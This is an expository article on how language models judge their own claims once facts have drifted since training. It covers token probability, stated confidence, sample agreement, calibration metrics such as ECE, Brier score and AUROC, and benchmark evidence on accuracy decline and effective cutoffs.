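# How language models judge their own claims when the world has changed since training

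## What does a model have to go on when it judges its own claims?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one, usually one of the most likely. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. This training also stores many facts in the weights, so a model will complete "The capital of Peru is" with "Lima" even without a document or search tool. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone.

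A model's parametric knowledge goes out of date because its training text ends at some point and people keep using the model long afterwards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a documentation page for the model, gives June 2026 as the end of the training data, 1 September 2026 as the release date and 1 September 2027 as the earliest retirement date. The model will stay in service until at least fourteen months after its newest training text. Anthropic lists the same June 2026 date for all four models in its current line-up, including the newer Fable 5.2.

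A model's published cutoff date only roughly marks where its knowledge ends. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a model card, gives March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. Anthropic distinguishes the date the training data ends from a "reliable" cutoff, up to which the model's knowledge is most complete. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says the data ends in July 2025. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test that asks models about dated events, found that a single model can have several partial cutoffs. It also found gaps of months to years between the cutoff a developer declares and the effective cutoff, the date up to which a model demonstrably knows facts.

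Information from after the training cutoff has to reach the model in some other way. A user can type it into the prompt, software can retrieve documents and add them to the prompt, or the model can call a tool. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 and lists web search and file search among the supported tools. The only other option is to change the weights, which developers rarely do after releasing a model. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, a deployed frontier model's weights stay frozen, and its "memory" of a user is a set of notes in a separate database that the software looks up when needed.

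Training a fact into a model's weights is also a poor substitute for stating it in the prompt. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares Qwen3 models trained on invented facts with the original model reading the same facts in its prompt. Training on a bare statement mostly taught the models to recite it, and they scored 27.4 points lower on using the fact than on reciting it. Adding varied restatements to the training data cut the gap to 5.4 points.

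### Four ways for a claim to fail

Some claims were wrong when they were written and will stay wrong. For example, the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break* premiered on 4 April 2017, and a web page that gives the premiere date as 30 May is giving the date of the last episode.

An outdated claim was true when the training data were written and has since stopped being true. Llama 2, a model whose training data end in September 2022, named Tom Wolf when asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024. Wolf was governor at the cutoff, and by 2024 the governor was Josh Shapiro. The example comes from Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, who give the idea an exact form. Write $a^*(\phi, t)$ for the correct answer about a fact $\phi$ at time $t$, and $\tau$ for the model's cutoff. The fact has drifted for that model when

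$$a^*(\phi, \tau) \neq a^*(\phi, t_{\text{now}}).$$

Whether a fact has drifted depends on both the fact and the model. On the same day, the same fact can have drifted for Llama 2 but not for a model with a later cutoff.

Sources disagree about some claims, such as that fasting is good for people with diabetes. A few small studies found weight loss and lower insulin needs, while other sources advise people with diabetes against fasting. A model that answers with a flat yes takes one side of an unresolved dispute, and a newer page doesn't settle the dispute just because it is newer.

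Finally, the matter may still be unfolding. On the morning after an earthquake, "forty people died" may match the official count and still be far from the final figure. No final answer exists yet, whereas somebody could look up the correct update to an outdated claim.

The *Prison Break* and fasting examples come from *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), which sorts the reasons why search results disagree and gives a proper response to each: prefer the recent source when information is outdated, report the debate neutrally when opinions or research conflict, ignore the unreliable page when there is misinformation, and merge partial answers that only look incompatible (whether public transport is better than driving depends on the city). The scheme has no class for events in progress, although the annotators never needed the "other" label on 458 questions, probably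 because of which questions were chosen. Misinformation turned up only five times, so few that *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) planted false material to test for it.

The four kinds need different fixes, and a user cannot tell from a single number such as "80% sure" which fix is needed. A claim can also move from one kind to another. The earthquake count, for example, will be an outdated claim by the end of the week.

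### Three signals from inside the model

Self-evaluation is any procedure a model uses to estimate whether its own claim is true. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) groups the methods that need no extra training into three families: probability, stated confidence, and consistency among repeated answers.

Token probability comes for free, since the model computes it anyway. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, given the prompt $x$, is the product of the steps:

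$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1}).$$

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer, so researchers often take its $T$-th root, $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities. The inverse of that mean is the perplexity. For an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the product is 0.684, the mean is about 0.88 and the perplexity is about 1.14. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 10 means it was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

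The probability a model gives an answer measures how expected that string of words is, so "Shapiro" and "Josh Shapiro" split the probability even though they are the same answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a common remedy called semantic entropy, which involves drawing several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing, and measuring how widely the probability spreads over the groups. A high value means that the probability is spread over answers with different meanings.

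Getting a model to state its confidence in words takes only a request. The model can attach a figure to its answer ("90% sure") or give the probability that a finished answer is correct, written P(True). It can also predict, before answering, whether it will get the question right, written P(IK) for "I know". All of these measure what the model writes when someone asks about its confidence, so the result can depend on how they ask. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, held the answers to 99 quiz questions fixed and changed only the wording of the confidence request, which moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across an 80% confidence threshold. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write that chat-trained models are more confident in an answer presented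 as their own than in the same answer coming from the user.

A model's prediction of whether it can solve a problem can also become outdated when training changes the model, even if the world stays the same. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) found that models without training in self-assessment tended to overestimate what they could solve. Training them on correct labels ("can solve", "cannot solve") changed the ability that the labels described. On average, models trained on the labels alone kept only about a third of their mathematics performance. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct predictions left the ability intact.

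Agreement among samples is the method behind self-consistency. The program asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts. If the original answer is $c$ and the program draws $K$ more, the score is

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[\,c \text{ matches sample } k\,].$$

With many samples, $s$ approaches the total probability that the model gives to that answer across all its wordings. So agreement measures how concentrated the model's own distribution is. The samples aren't independent evidence, because they all come from the same model and can repeat the same mistake. In the tests by Meyer and colleagues, one model made nine errors, and in four of them all three extra samples repeated the wrong answer. For the other model, this happened in two of eight errors. Agreement can be a much less reliable sign of correctness on harder benchmarks.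 *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when at least 80% of the answers from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, agreed, the majority answer was wrong in 48% of cases.

All three signals are determined by the model's weights, the prompt and the random draws. Whether a claim is true depends on the claim and the date. If Pennsylvania elects somebody else within a year, a true answer becomes false, but with the same weights, prompt and draws, the signals don't change. Adding today's date or a fresh news article to the prompt may change them, but then the new information came from the prompt. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to describe themselves consistently, makes a related point about calibration in general: a model can state how likely it is to be correct, but it cannot compute whether it was correct, and checking that requires an outside source of truth.

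### Calibration and its measures

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its claims that prove correct. For example, about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence should be true. Calibration is a property of a set of claims, and it differs from accuracy, since a model that is right only half the time is perfectly calibrated if it always states 50% confidence.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense set out the usual measures, each of which needs just two things per claim, a confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and a mark $y_i$ that is 1 for true and 0 for false. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ claims into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

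$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

ECE depends on how one draws the bins, and a model can bring it to zero by attaching its overall accuracy to every claim. The Brier score avoids that trick. It is the mean squared error,

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2,$$

and the way to minimize it is to report the true probabilities. Lower is better for both.

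AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly drawn true claim has higher confidence than a randomly drawn false one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on how the claims are ranked, so adding the same amount to every confidence leaves it unchanged, and a very overconfident model can still score well.

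Selective prediction needs a confidence signal that ranks claims by how likely they are to be correct. The model answers only when its confidence clears a threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate on those answers. Lowering the threshold step by step traces a risk-coverage curve, and the area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage. A good signal keeps this area small by ranking the claims most likely to be wrong last.

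A model might make 100 claims, each at 90% confidence. If 90 were true at its training cutoff and 20 of those have since become outdated, 70 are true today.

| | At the cutoff | Today | Today, with every confidence lowered to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Risk at full coverage | 10% | 30% | 30% |

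The model still writes the same sentences with the same token probabilities and perplexity, but its calibration has gone from perfect to poor. Lowering every confidence to 70% corrects the ECE, but finding that figure requires checking the claims against the present world, and the adjustment doesn't show which 20 claims are outdated. Abstaining below a confidence threshold doesn't help either, because every claim has the same confidence.

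A model could judge its claims better if it knew which ones were likely to go out of date. Suppose 50 of the 100 claims concern settled matters and 50 concern office-holders, 45 in each half were true at the cutoff, and all 20 that have since become false concern office-holders. A model that assigns 90% confidence to the settled half and 50% to the rest again has an ECE of zero, with a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of about 0.74. If it answers only the settled half, its coverage is 50% and its risk is 10%. To assign these confidences, the model needs an estimate of the probability that a fact has changed, which none of the three signals is meant to provide.

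A benchmark can reveal the decline only if its answer key is up to date. With a key from before the cutoff, 90 of the 100 claims would still be marked correct, and the model would appear perfectly calibrated indefinitely. Errors in a key can also make a model look worse calibrated than it is. Meyer and colleagues found a quiz key that credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles. The model correctly answered eight, but the uncorrected scoring made it look overconfident. Developers seldom publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none reported calibration.

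### How the signals do when facts move

The signals can work well for facts that don't change. In the same quiz test, confidence stated along with the answer reached an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5, much higher than agreement among samples (0.765 and 0.790). These numbers are rough because each model made only eight or nine errors, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that whether stated or token confidence performs better can depend on how they are measured. The quiz test also left out claims whose truth changes over time, so its results don't show how reliable confidence is for those claims.

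Elbadry and colleagues tested whether measures of a model's confidence could identify facts that had changed since training. They asked six open models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, 3,511 questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners, and checked the answers against dated records. Token probability, several kinds of entropy and semantic entropy all scored between 0.49 and 0.54 on average, about as good as a coin toss. They did not include stated confidence in the comparison.

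The signals still catch some outdated answers, because the model is somewhat less confident in them on average. Average entropy, which rises as confidence falls, was 1.12 for correct answers on unchanged facts, 1.99 when the model named a past office-holder and 2.93 when it produced a name that appears nowhere in the records. But 31% of the outdated answers were more confident than the typical correct answer, and a screen for high entropy missed 55% of all outdated answers. The paper's explanation is that confidence tracks how strongly the model retrieves an answer, and the model strongly retrieves the name of a former governor who appears often in years of training text.

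The researchers got much better results, 0.83 to 0.95, with a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations. They trained it on examples they had labelled as changed or unchanged using a database snapshot from April 2026, more than a year and a half after the models' latest cutoff.

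## How much worse do models get on what happened after their training?

A model may score lower on newer text because its training data is out of date or because the newer text is harder to predict. To separate these causes, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, trained two models for each test on the same amount of text, then tested both on the same 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019. The first model's training text ended in September 2017. The
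second model, the control, was also trained on documents from 2018 and 2019, but not on the test documents. Anything that makes the test text inherently hard to predict affects both models, so the difference between their scores should come from the age of the training text.

The older training text led to higher perplexity on all three collections:

| Test text | Perplexity, control | Perplexity, trained to September 2017 | Rise | Share of the control's training text from 2018–2019 |
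|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Larger news collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% | 34.8% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% | 14.5% |

A 16% rise in perplexity means that the model assigns about 14% less probability to the actual next word on average. The rise was largest where the control model had been trained on the most text from the test period, so the size of the rise depends partly on how recent the control's training data was.

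The gap between the models widened over the two test years. To test longer delays, the researchers kept the test set fixed and trained eleven models on equally large sets of text, moving the end date back six months at a time, as far as September 2012. Perplexity kept rising as the time between the training and test text grew. Increasing the model's size from 287 million to 448 million parameters lowered perplexity throughout, but it still rose at about the same rate. By late 2019, the small control model had lower perplexity than the larger model trained on older text.

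Performance declined fastest on names and numbers, and faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. The researchers also picked out 287 words that were new or had become much more common, such as "Novichok". The older model's perplexity on these words was about 110, compared with 22 for all words. It was 695 the first time such a word appeared in a document, but 76 the second time if the first mention was still in the model's context, because the model could then copy the word.

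The same contrast appeared in question answering. When models had to say who held various government posts in 2019 without any documents, those whose training text ended earlier were substantially less accurate. But when the test supplied a 2009 news story with the question, a model trained on text up to the end of 2008 did exactly as well as one trained on text up to the end of 2009.

Later work found the same pattern in other kinds of text. In *TimeLMs*, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) updated a model with 4.2 million new tweets every quarter and tested each version on tweets from 2020 and 2021. A variant of perplexity for models that fill in blanks rose by almost 10% after a year. The version from early 2020 did 13.7% worse on tweets from late 2021 than on those from its own quarter. *TiC-LM* (2025) provides a much larger test bed for updating models over time, with up to 2.9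 trillion tokens from web crawls in 114 months.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate model of 411 million parameters on each year of three large web collections. Write $L(s,t)$ for the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on text from year $t$ of a model trained on text from year $s$. The cost of the mismatch is then

$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t),$$

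which compares each model with one trained on the test year itself. The cost was small for neighbouring years and grew smoothly with distance. It was higher when the test text was newer than the training text than the other way round, probably because people in 2020 still wrote about 2015, while nobody in 2015 could write about the events of 2020.

### From predicting text to answering questions

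Perplexity covers every word, including many unrelated to current events, so the declines on factual questions can be much larger. For *TiEBe*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions between 2015 and April 2025, and tested nine models on them. Accuracy was fairly stable for events up to 2022 and dropped markedly for events from 2023 to 2025, when the models' stated cutoffs fall.

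The most useful comparison in that study is between two OpenAI models. GPT-4o has a stated cutoff of October 2023, and GPT-4.1's knowledge runs to about the middle of 2024. GPT-4.1 led by 14 percentage points overall but by only 2 points on events before 2023. If every question counts equally, that implies a lead of roughly 30 points on later events. Both models answered the same questions, so harder questions alone can't explain the larger lead on later events, and most of the increase probably comes from GPT-4.1's newer training data.

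In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested models on forecasting questions, such as which range President Biden's approval rating would fall into on 7 June 2024. GPT-4o was right on 62% of questions from before its release and 39% of those from after it. A GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell from 66% to between 36% and 47%, depending on the period. But the study used the release date as the cutoff. The outcomes of many earlier questions could already have been in the training data, so the drop partly reflects the difference between remembering a result and predicting one. Most of the models did better on older questions than on those from shortly before their release, so the decline seems to start before that cutoff.

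The most dramatic figures come from fact-checking. *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models to label claims as true, false or "Unknown", and compared results for claims from before 2024 with results for claims from 2025. Its main score, macro F1, is the average of two scores, one for true claims and one for false claims, each of which combines precision and recall. It also measured the correlation between verdicts and truth, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

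| Model | F1, older claims | F1, newer claims | Correlation, newer claims | "Unknown", older claims | "Unknown", newer claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.9 | 64.4 | 0.29 | 5.6% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 70.1 | 48.7 | −0.02 | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.8 | 54.2 | 0.09 | 8.3% | 19.3% |
| Moonshot-V1 | 68.6 | 51.6 | 0.18 | 6.9% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.9 | 45.4 | −0.07 | 8.3% | 29.8% |
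| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.4 | 48.5 | 0.00 | 10.8% | 29.3% |
| Qwen-Plus | 64.8 | 51.9 | 0.04 | 11.1% | 20.5% |

GPT-4o's score fell from 70.07% to 48.74% on the newer claims, where its verdicts had essentially no relation to the truth. The paper's text describes this as a fall in accuracy, but its table lists the figures as F1.

This fall could come from the cutoff, from a larger share of news events among the newer claims, or from both. The benchmark mixes general knowledge with rumours and news events, and the newer claims probably include less general knowledge. On news events of all dates, GPT-4o had an F1 of 49.0 and answered "Unknown" 32% of the time, almost the same as on the newer claims.

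Web search raised GPT-4o's F1 on the whole benchmark from 64.5 to 83.8. This overstates the benefit of search, because the researchers reran only the claims that the model had first got wrong, so search had no chance to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### A study in which models did better after the cutoff

Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*. They gave five models 61,514 claims in 30 languages that professional fact-checkers had already judged. GPT-3.5's accuracy was 66.05% on claims from before its training cutoff and 79.75% on later ones. The corresponding figures were 72.57% and 80.45% for GPT-4o, and 63.33% and 68.55% for the small version of Llama 3.1.

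One explanation is that a claim made after the cutoff can concern an event from before it. A politician in 2024 may repeat a false story about the 2020 pandemic, and the correction could have been in the training data of a model with a 2023 cutoff. The researchers checked this with about 3,000 newer claims, using GPT-4o to pick out those about events after each model's cutoff. GPT-4o's own verdicts were correct 83.5% of the time on these claims and 81.7% of the time on the others. Old events therefore don't seem to explain much of the result, although GPT-4o isn't ideal for identifying events that happened after its own training.

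Another possibility is that OpenAI trained the models on newer data after the stated cutoff. Saju and colleagues cite OpenAI's release notes, which describe updates of this kind. But this can't explain the small Llama model's gain, because the researchers had downloaded its weights and run it on their own server.

The share of false claims could matter more. Fact-checkers tend to choose claims that look suspicious, and the study counted "partly false" and "misleading" as false, so "false" is probably the right answer for most claims. Suppose 66% of the older claims and 80% of the newer ones are false. A program that always answers "false" would be 66% accurate on the older claims and 80% accurate on the newer ones. The study doesn't report these shares by date, so this is only a possible explanation. The researchers also suspect that models rely on the style of a claim, such as how formal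 or detailed it is, and the style of false claims may not change much from year to year.

The two fact-checking studies use different scores, which could partly explain why their results differ. On a set of claims that is 80% false, a program that always answers "false" has an accuracy of 80% but a macro F1 of only 44%, because it never identifies a true claim. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge can therefore score well on accuracy but poorly on macro F1.

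The source of the claims also changed with their date. Claims up to 2020 came mostly from an existing collection, and newer ones came from a feed of fact-checks in a different format. All the claims after GPT-3.5's September 2021 cutoff came from the feed. The model's odds of a correct verdict also rose by about 10% with each later year of claims, which looks more like a gradual change in the claims than an effect of the cutoff.

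The accuracy figures leave out claims on which a model gave no verdict. GPT-4o gave a verdict on only 917 of the 1,970 claims about events after its cutoff. It was right on 83.5% of those 917, or about 39% of all 1,970.

### What else changes with the date

Question difficulty can vary from year to year even within the training period. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, on questions about news from 2007 to 2020, and scores rose for more recent years. These questions all predate the models' training cutoff by years, so the rise has nothing to do with missing knowledge. On a task of predicting scientific citations, the same models' scores fell over time. Anyone comparing scores before and after a cutoff can easily mistake a trend like this for an effect of the cutoff.

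In the same study, across 19 open models and 12 benchmarks, using a model's score from the latest year as the forecast for the next year gave about a third less error than using its average score over all earlier years.

Leakage can also create a drop at the cutoff. If the older test questions appeared in the training data, a model can recall their answers, which inflates its score on them. The drop then reflects both this inflation and the model's lack of newer knowledge. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) reduces this risk by generating the questions in its Daily Oracle benchmark from events that first occur on the day a news article appears. Leakage can affect newer questions too if a developer updates a model without changing the stated cutoff.

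The way researchers write the questions can make the drop disappear. *Test of Time* (2025) used a language model to write questions from scientific papers and found no decline after the cutoff in eight frontier models over 26 months. When the researchers turned the same papers into fill-in-the-blank questions, the decline appeared. A decline on existing coding problems and Wikipedia questions also disappeared when a language model rephrased them. So steady accuracy across the cutoff doesn't prove that a model copes well with new events. But machine-written questions don't always hide the decline. Almeida and colleagues used questions written by DeepSeek-V3 and still found a clear drop.

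A model can also get a few newer questions right without having seen the events. In *LLMLagBench*, one model earned full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff. *LLMLagBench* treats this as a sign of evaluation error. General knowledge may still be enough to answer some questions that look unpredictable.

### New events and changed facts

Many of these tests mix two kinds of missing knowledge. A model has no stored answer about an entirely new event and may refuse or make one up, but it has an outdated answer about a fact that has changed. Almeida and colleagues told their question writer to avoid constantly changing information, so their results are mainly about new events. The questions about office-holders in *Mind the Gap* are closer to a test of changed facts.

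The numbers for changed facts are less complete. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), which reviews such tests, reports that accuracy on the evolveQA benchmark fell by 6% to 31% on facts that had changed. The benchmark draws on dated reports from two cloud computing services and the World Health Organization. Models often gave an outdated answer to an open question but chose the current one from a list of options. In those cases they had learned the newer fact but didn't recall it without the options, a problem that a multiple-choice test would miss.

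Models have a similar problem with software, because the correct way to call a function can change between versions of a library. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tested thirteen models from four families and found that errors on changed functions came from mixing up versions rather than inventing functions. Stating the required version in the prompt didn't help, but adding the documentation helped substantially. Larger models in the same family had the same weakness, and newer generations still had it to a lesser degree.

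Clinical guidelines also change, and outdated answers about them can harm patients. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) used 721 multiple-choice questions based on successive guidelines. More than ten frontier models had trouble matching medical knowledge to the right point in time, and letting systems search for documents solved only part of the problem.

Other tests check whether a model notices a mismatch in time. According to *TIME* (2026), EvolveBench includes invalid timestamps and cases where the supplied text and the question refer to different periods. *Time Present and Time Past* describes a 2025 test of this kind on which all 15 models struggled.

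### Does confidence fall along with accuracy?

There is little evidence on how calibration differs before and after the cutoff. The main studies above report perplexity, accuracy or refusals, but not calibration error or Brier scores for each period.

A model can have higher perplexity on new text without being less confident in its own answers. Suppose it gives "Wolf" a 90% probability as the name of Pennsylvania's governor and gives "Shapiro", the correct name, 1%. Its perplexity on "Shapiro" is 100, even though it is very confident in its answer, "Wolf".

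Refusals are the closest thing to a measure of confidence in most of these studies, and they tend to be more common on newer claims and questions. All seven models in *RealFactBench* answered "Unknown" more often on newer claims, and most of the models that Almeida and colleagues tested refused more questions about 2023 to 2025. That study marked every refusal as wrong, so its drop in accuracy includes appropriate admissions of ignorance as well as false answers. In the follow-up by Saju and colleagues, GPT-3.5 gave no verdict on 34.7% of the newest claims, up from 16.6% in the main study, while the rates for the open models hardly changed.

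More refusals don't necessarily make the remaining answers reliable. GPT-4o declined to judge 29% of the newer claims in *RealFactBench*, nearly four times its rate on older claims, but its correlation with the truth was still about zero. The extra refusals apparently didn't filter out the claims it would have misjudged.

Refusal also depends heavily on how developers train a model. *LLMLagBench* measured refusal rates on questions about events after the cutoff that ranged from 13% for a small Gemma 3 model to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and attributed the range to differences in training after the initial learning from text. A developer can teach a model to decline questions about recent dates without improving its estimate of which answers are wrong. That rule would catch many questions about new events, but it could easily miss a question about a governor that mentions no date.

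## Does a model know what year it is and where its knowledge ends?

A question such as "Who governs Pennsylvania?" mentions no date, so a model needs two other dates to work out how old its answer might be: today's date and the date where its own knowledge ends. If $t_{\text{now}}$ is today's date and $\tau$ is the effective cutoff, the age of the model's newest knowledge is

$$\text{age} = t_{\text{now}} - \tau.$$

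Suppose a model has an effective cutoff of June 2026 and someone uses it in June 2027. If the model takes the current date to be June 2026, it will calculate the age of its knowledge as zero and have no reason to allow for changes in office-holders. If it has the right date but places its cutoff in June 2025, it will calculate the age as two years instead of one and discount accurate information from the year before its actual cutoff.

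A model's weights don't track the current date, and nothing in the training text marks where it ends. Software can put today's date in the prompt, as Llama 3's system prompt does, although some chatbots have rejected the true date. A developer can also add the model's stated cutoff, but this may differ from its effective cutoff by months or years.

### The year a model assumes

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) uses two tests to find out which year models take to be the present. In the first, the researchers gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of a past form as the next word ("was", "were") with that of a present or future form ("is", "are", "will"). They repeated this for a range of years, and called the first year for which present and future forms are more likely than past ones the associative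 current year. In the second, they asked the model for the year in ten different wordings, and called the average answer the declarative current year.

The tense test locates the end of the training data quite well. Across 13 models that had only learned to predict text, the implied year was off by about ten months on average, while an older method based on perplexity was off by 2.7 years. Models seem to learn this from how often each year appears with each tense in the training text. The year implied by the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo2, an open model family, changed from 2021 to 2023 when it moved to a second stage of training on different text.

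Asking a model what year it is doesn't work reliably before fine-tuning. One small model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across different wordings of the question. After its developers fine-tuned it on example conversations, it answered 2023 every time. When researchers added 200 to every year in those conversations and repeated the fine-tuning, the model answered 2223. The year a model states therefore depends heavily on the years in its fine-tuning data.

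In the fine-tuned models, both tests gave a year within one year of the end of the training data. Without a date in the prompt, a model behaves as if no time has passed since its training, so it will tend to treat its knowledge as almost current.

A date in the prompt corrects the year a model states but mostly not the tense it uses. The researchers fine-tuned the small OLMo2 model with a prompt that gave the current year, then tried every year from 1900 to 2250 in that prompt. The model gave the right year in 94.6% of the 351 cases, but the year implied by its tense matched the prompt in only 1.7%. This is probably because fine-tuning teaches the model to copy the year from the prompt, while the link between years and tenses comes from far more text earlier in training. When the researchers disabled parts of the larger OLMo2-7B, they found that its results on the tense test consistently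 depended on how it processed the year in the sentence, much as fact recall depends on how it processes the name of a person or place. They found no consistent mechanism behind the stated year. Editing the small model's weights could shift either the stated year or the year implied by tense, but left the other almost unchanged.

The 1.7% figure overstates the problem for ordinary use because it counts only exact matches, and most of the target years were far from the present. The implied year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so at most 12 targets could have matched, and about six did. When the prompt gave 2029, more than five years after the end of the training data, the implied year moved to 2029. Some other models did better. Qwen3.5-27B stated the right year every time, and its choice of tense matched that year for 53.3% of targets, though the 9-billion-parameter version's tense matched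 for only 1.1%.

It's unclear whether the tense result matters for judging facts or only for grammar. A model could choose the wrong tense out of habit and still subtract its cutoff correctly from the date in the prompt. The study also gives some reason to think tense and factual knowledge are separate. When asked for the latest instance of 18 recurring events, such as the most recent host of the Summer Olympics, the OLMo2 models without fine-tuning gave the answer current at the end of their training data only 4% of the time and an older one 81% of the time, even though the tense test put them at about the right year. But the study didn't test whether shifting the implied year changes a model's factual answers or its confidence in them.

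A date in the prompt can change a model's judgement. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models monthly snapshots of US economic data and asked for hypotheses about the direction of the market, sometimes with a false date 66 months away from the true one. Many models became more pessimistic when the false date fell in a crisis, such as late 2008, even though the data came from another period. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap in the share of pessimistic answers between crisis months and calm ones was 49.5 percentage points larger when Jia sorted the answers by the false date than by the true one. All six models of the 2026 generation showed the effect.

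The date seems to work here by helping the model recall what it learned about that period. The model has no such information to recall for a date after its cutoff, so a later date can help it work out how old its knowledge is, but not what has changed since then.

### Where knowledge ends

To work out how old its knowledge is, the model also needs its effective cutoff. *LLMLagBench* estimates this cutoff with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, or about seven per week. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looks for dates when the average score falls to a new level. The study compares those dates with the cutoff the developer states and the one the model gives when asked.

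| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drops | Refusals after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
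| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |

Several models' scores drop more than once, so a single cutoff date doesn't describe their knowledge well. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. A user who relied on the 2025 cutoff would overestimate its knowledge of events from 2023 and 2024. The partial cutoffs may come from separate stages of training, but the developers haven't confirmed this.

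Even a model's stated knowledge cutoff can depend on the source. Anthropic gives March 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4 and says the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable" up to then. *Re-Search* (2026), a study of how models come up with research ideas, lists June 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B. For a Qwen model, it uses Jia's estimate because the developer gives no cutoff.

Asking the model for its cutoff date is no more reliable. Most of the models that *LLMLagBench* tested gave a date before their last measured drop. Several gave September 2021, the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, so they may be repeating a date that was common in text about chatbots. The four Llama models erred in the other direction, giving the developer's date, which was three to nine months after the last drop.

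Refusals don't reveal the effective cutoff either, since their frequency depends heavily on how developers train a model. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 29% of questions even about the period it answered most accurately. A high refusal rate can be appropriate for events after the cutoff, though. One version of Mistral Small answered only 15 questions about events from 2025 and got all of them wrong.

The effective cutoff also depends on the subject and on how researchers define it. Jia asked models which way the market had moved in a given month and set each model's cutoff at the last month for which it recalled a direction often enough. For the 12 models that did better than guessing, this cutoff fell between December 2023 and October 2025. Seven of them also had an official cutoff. The measured cutoff was earlier than the official one for five models, by up to eight months, the same for one, and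 a month later for one.

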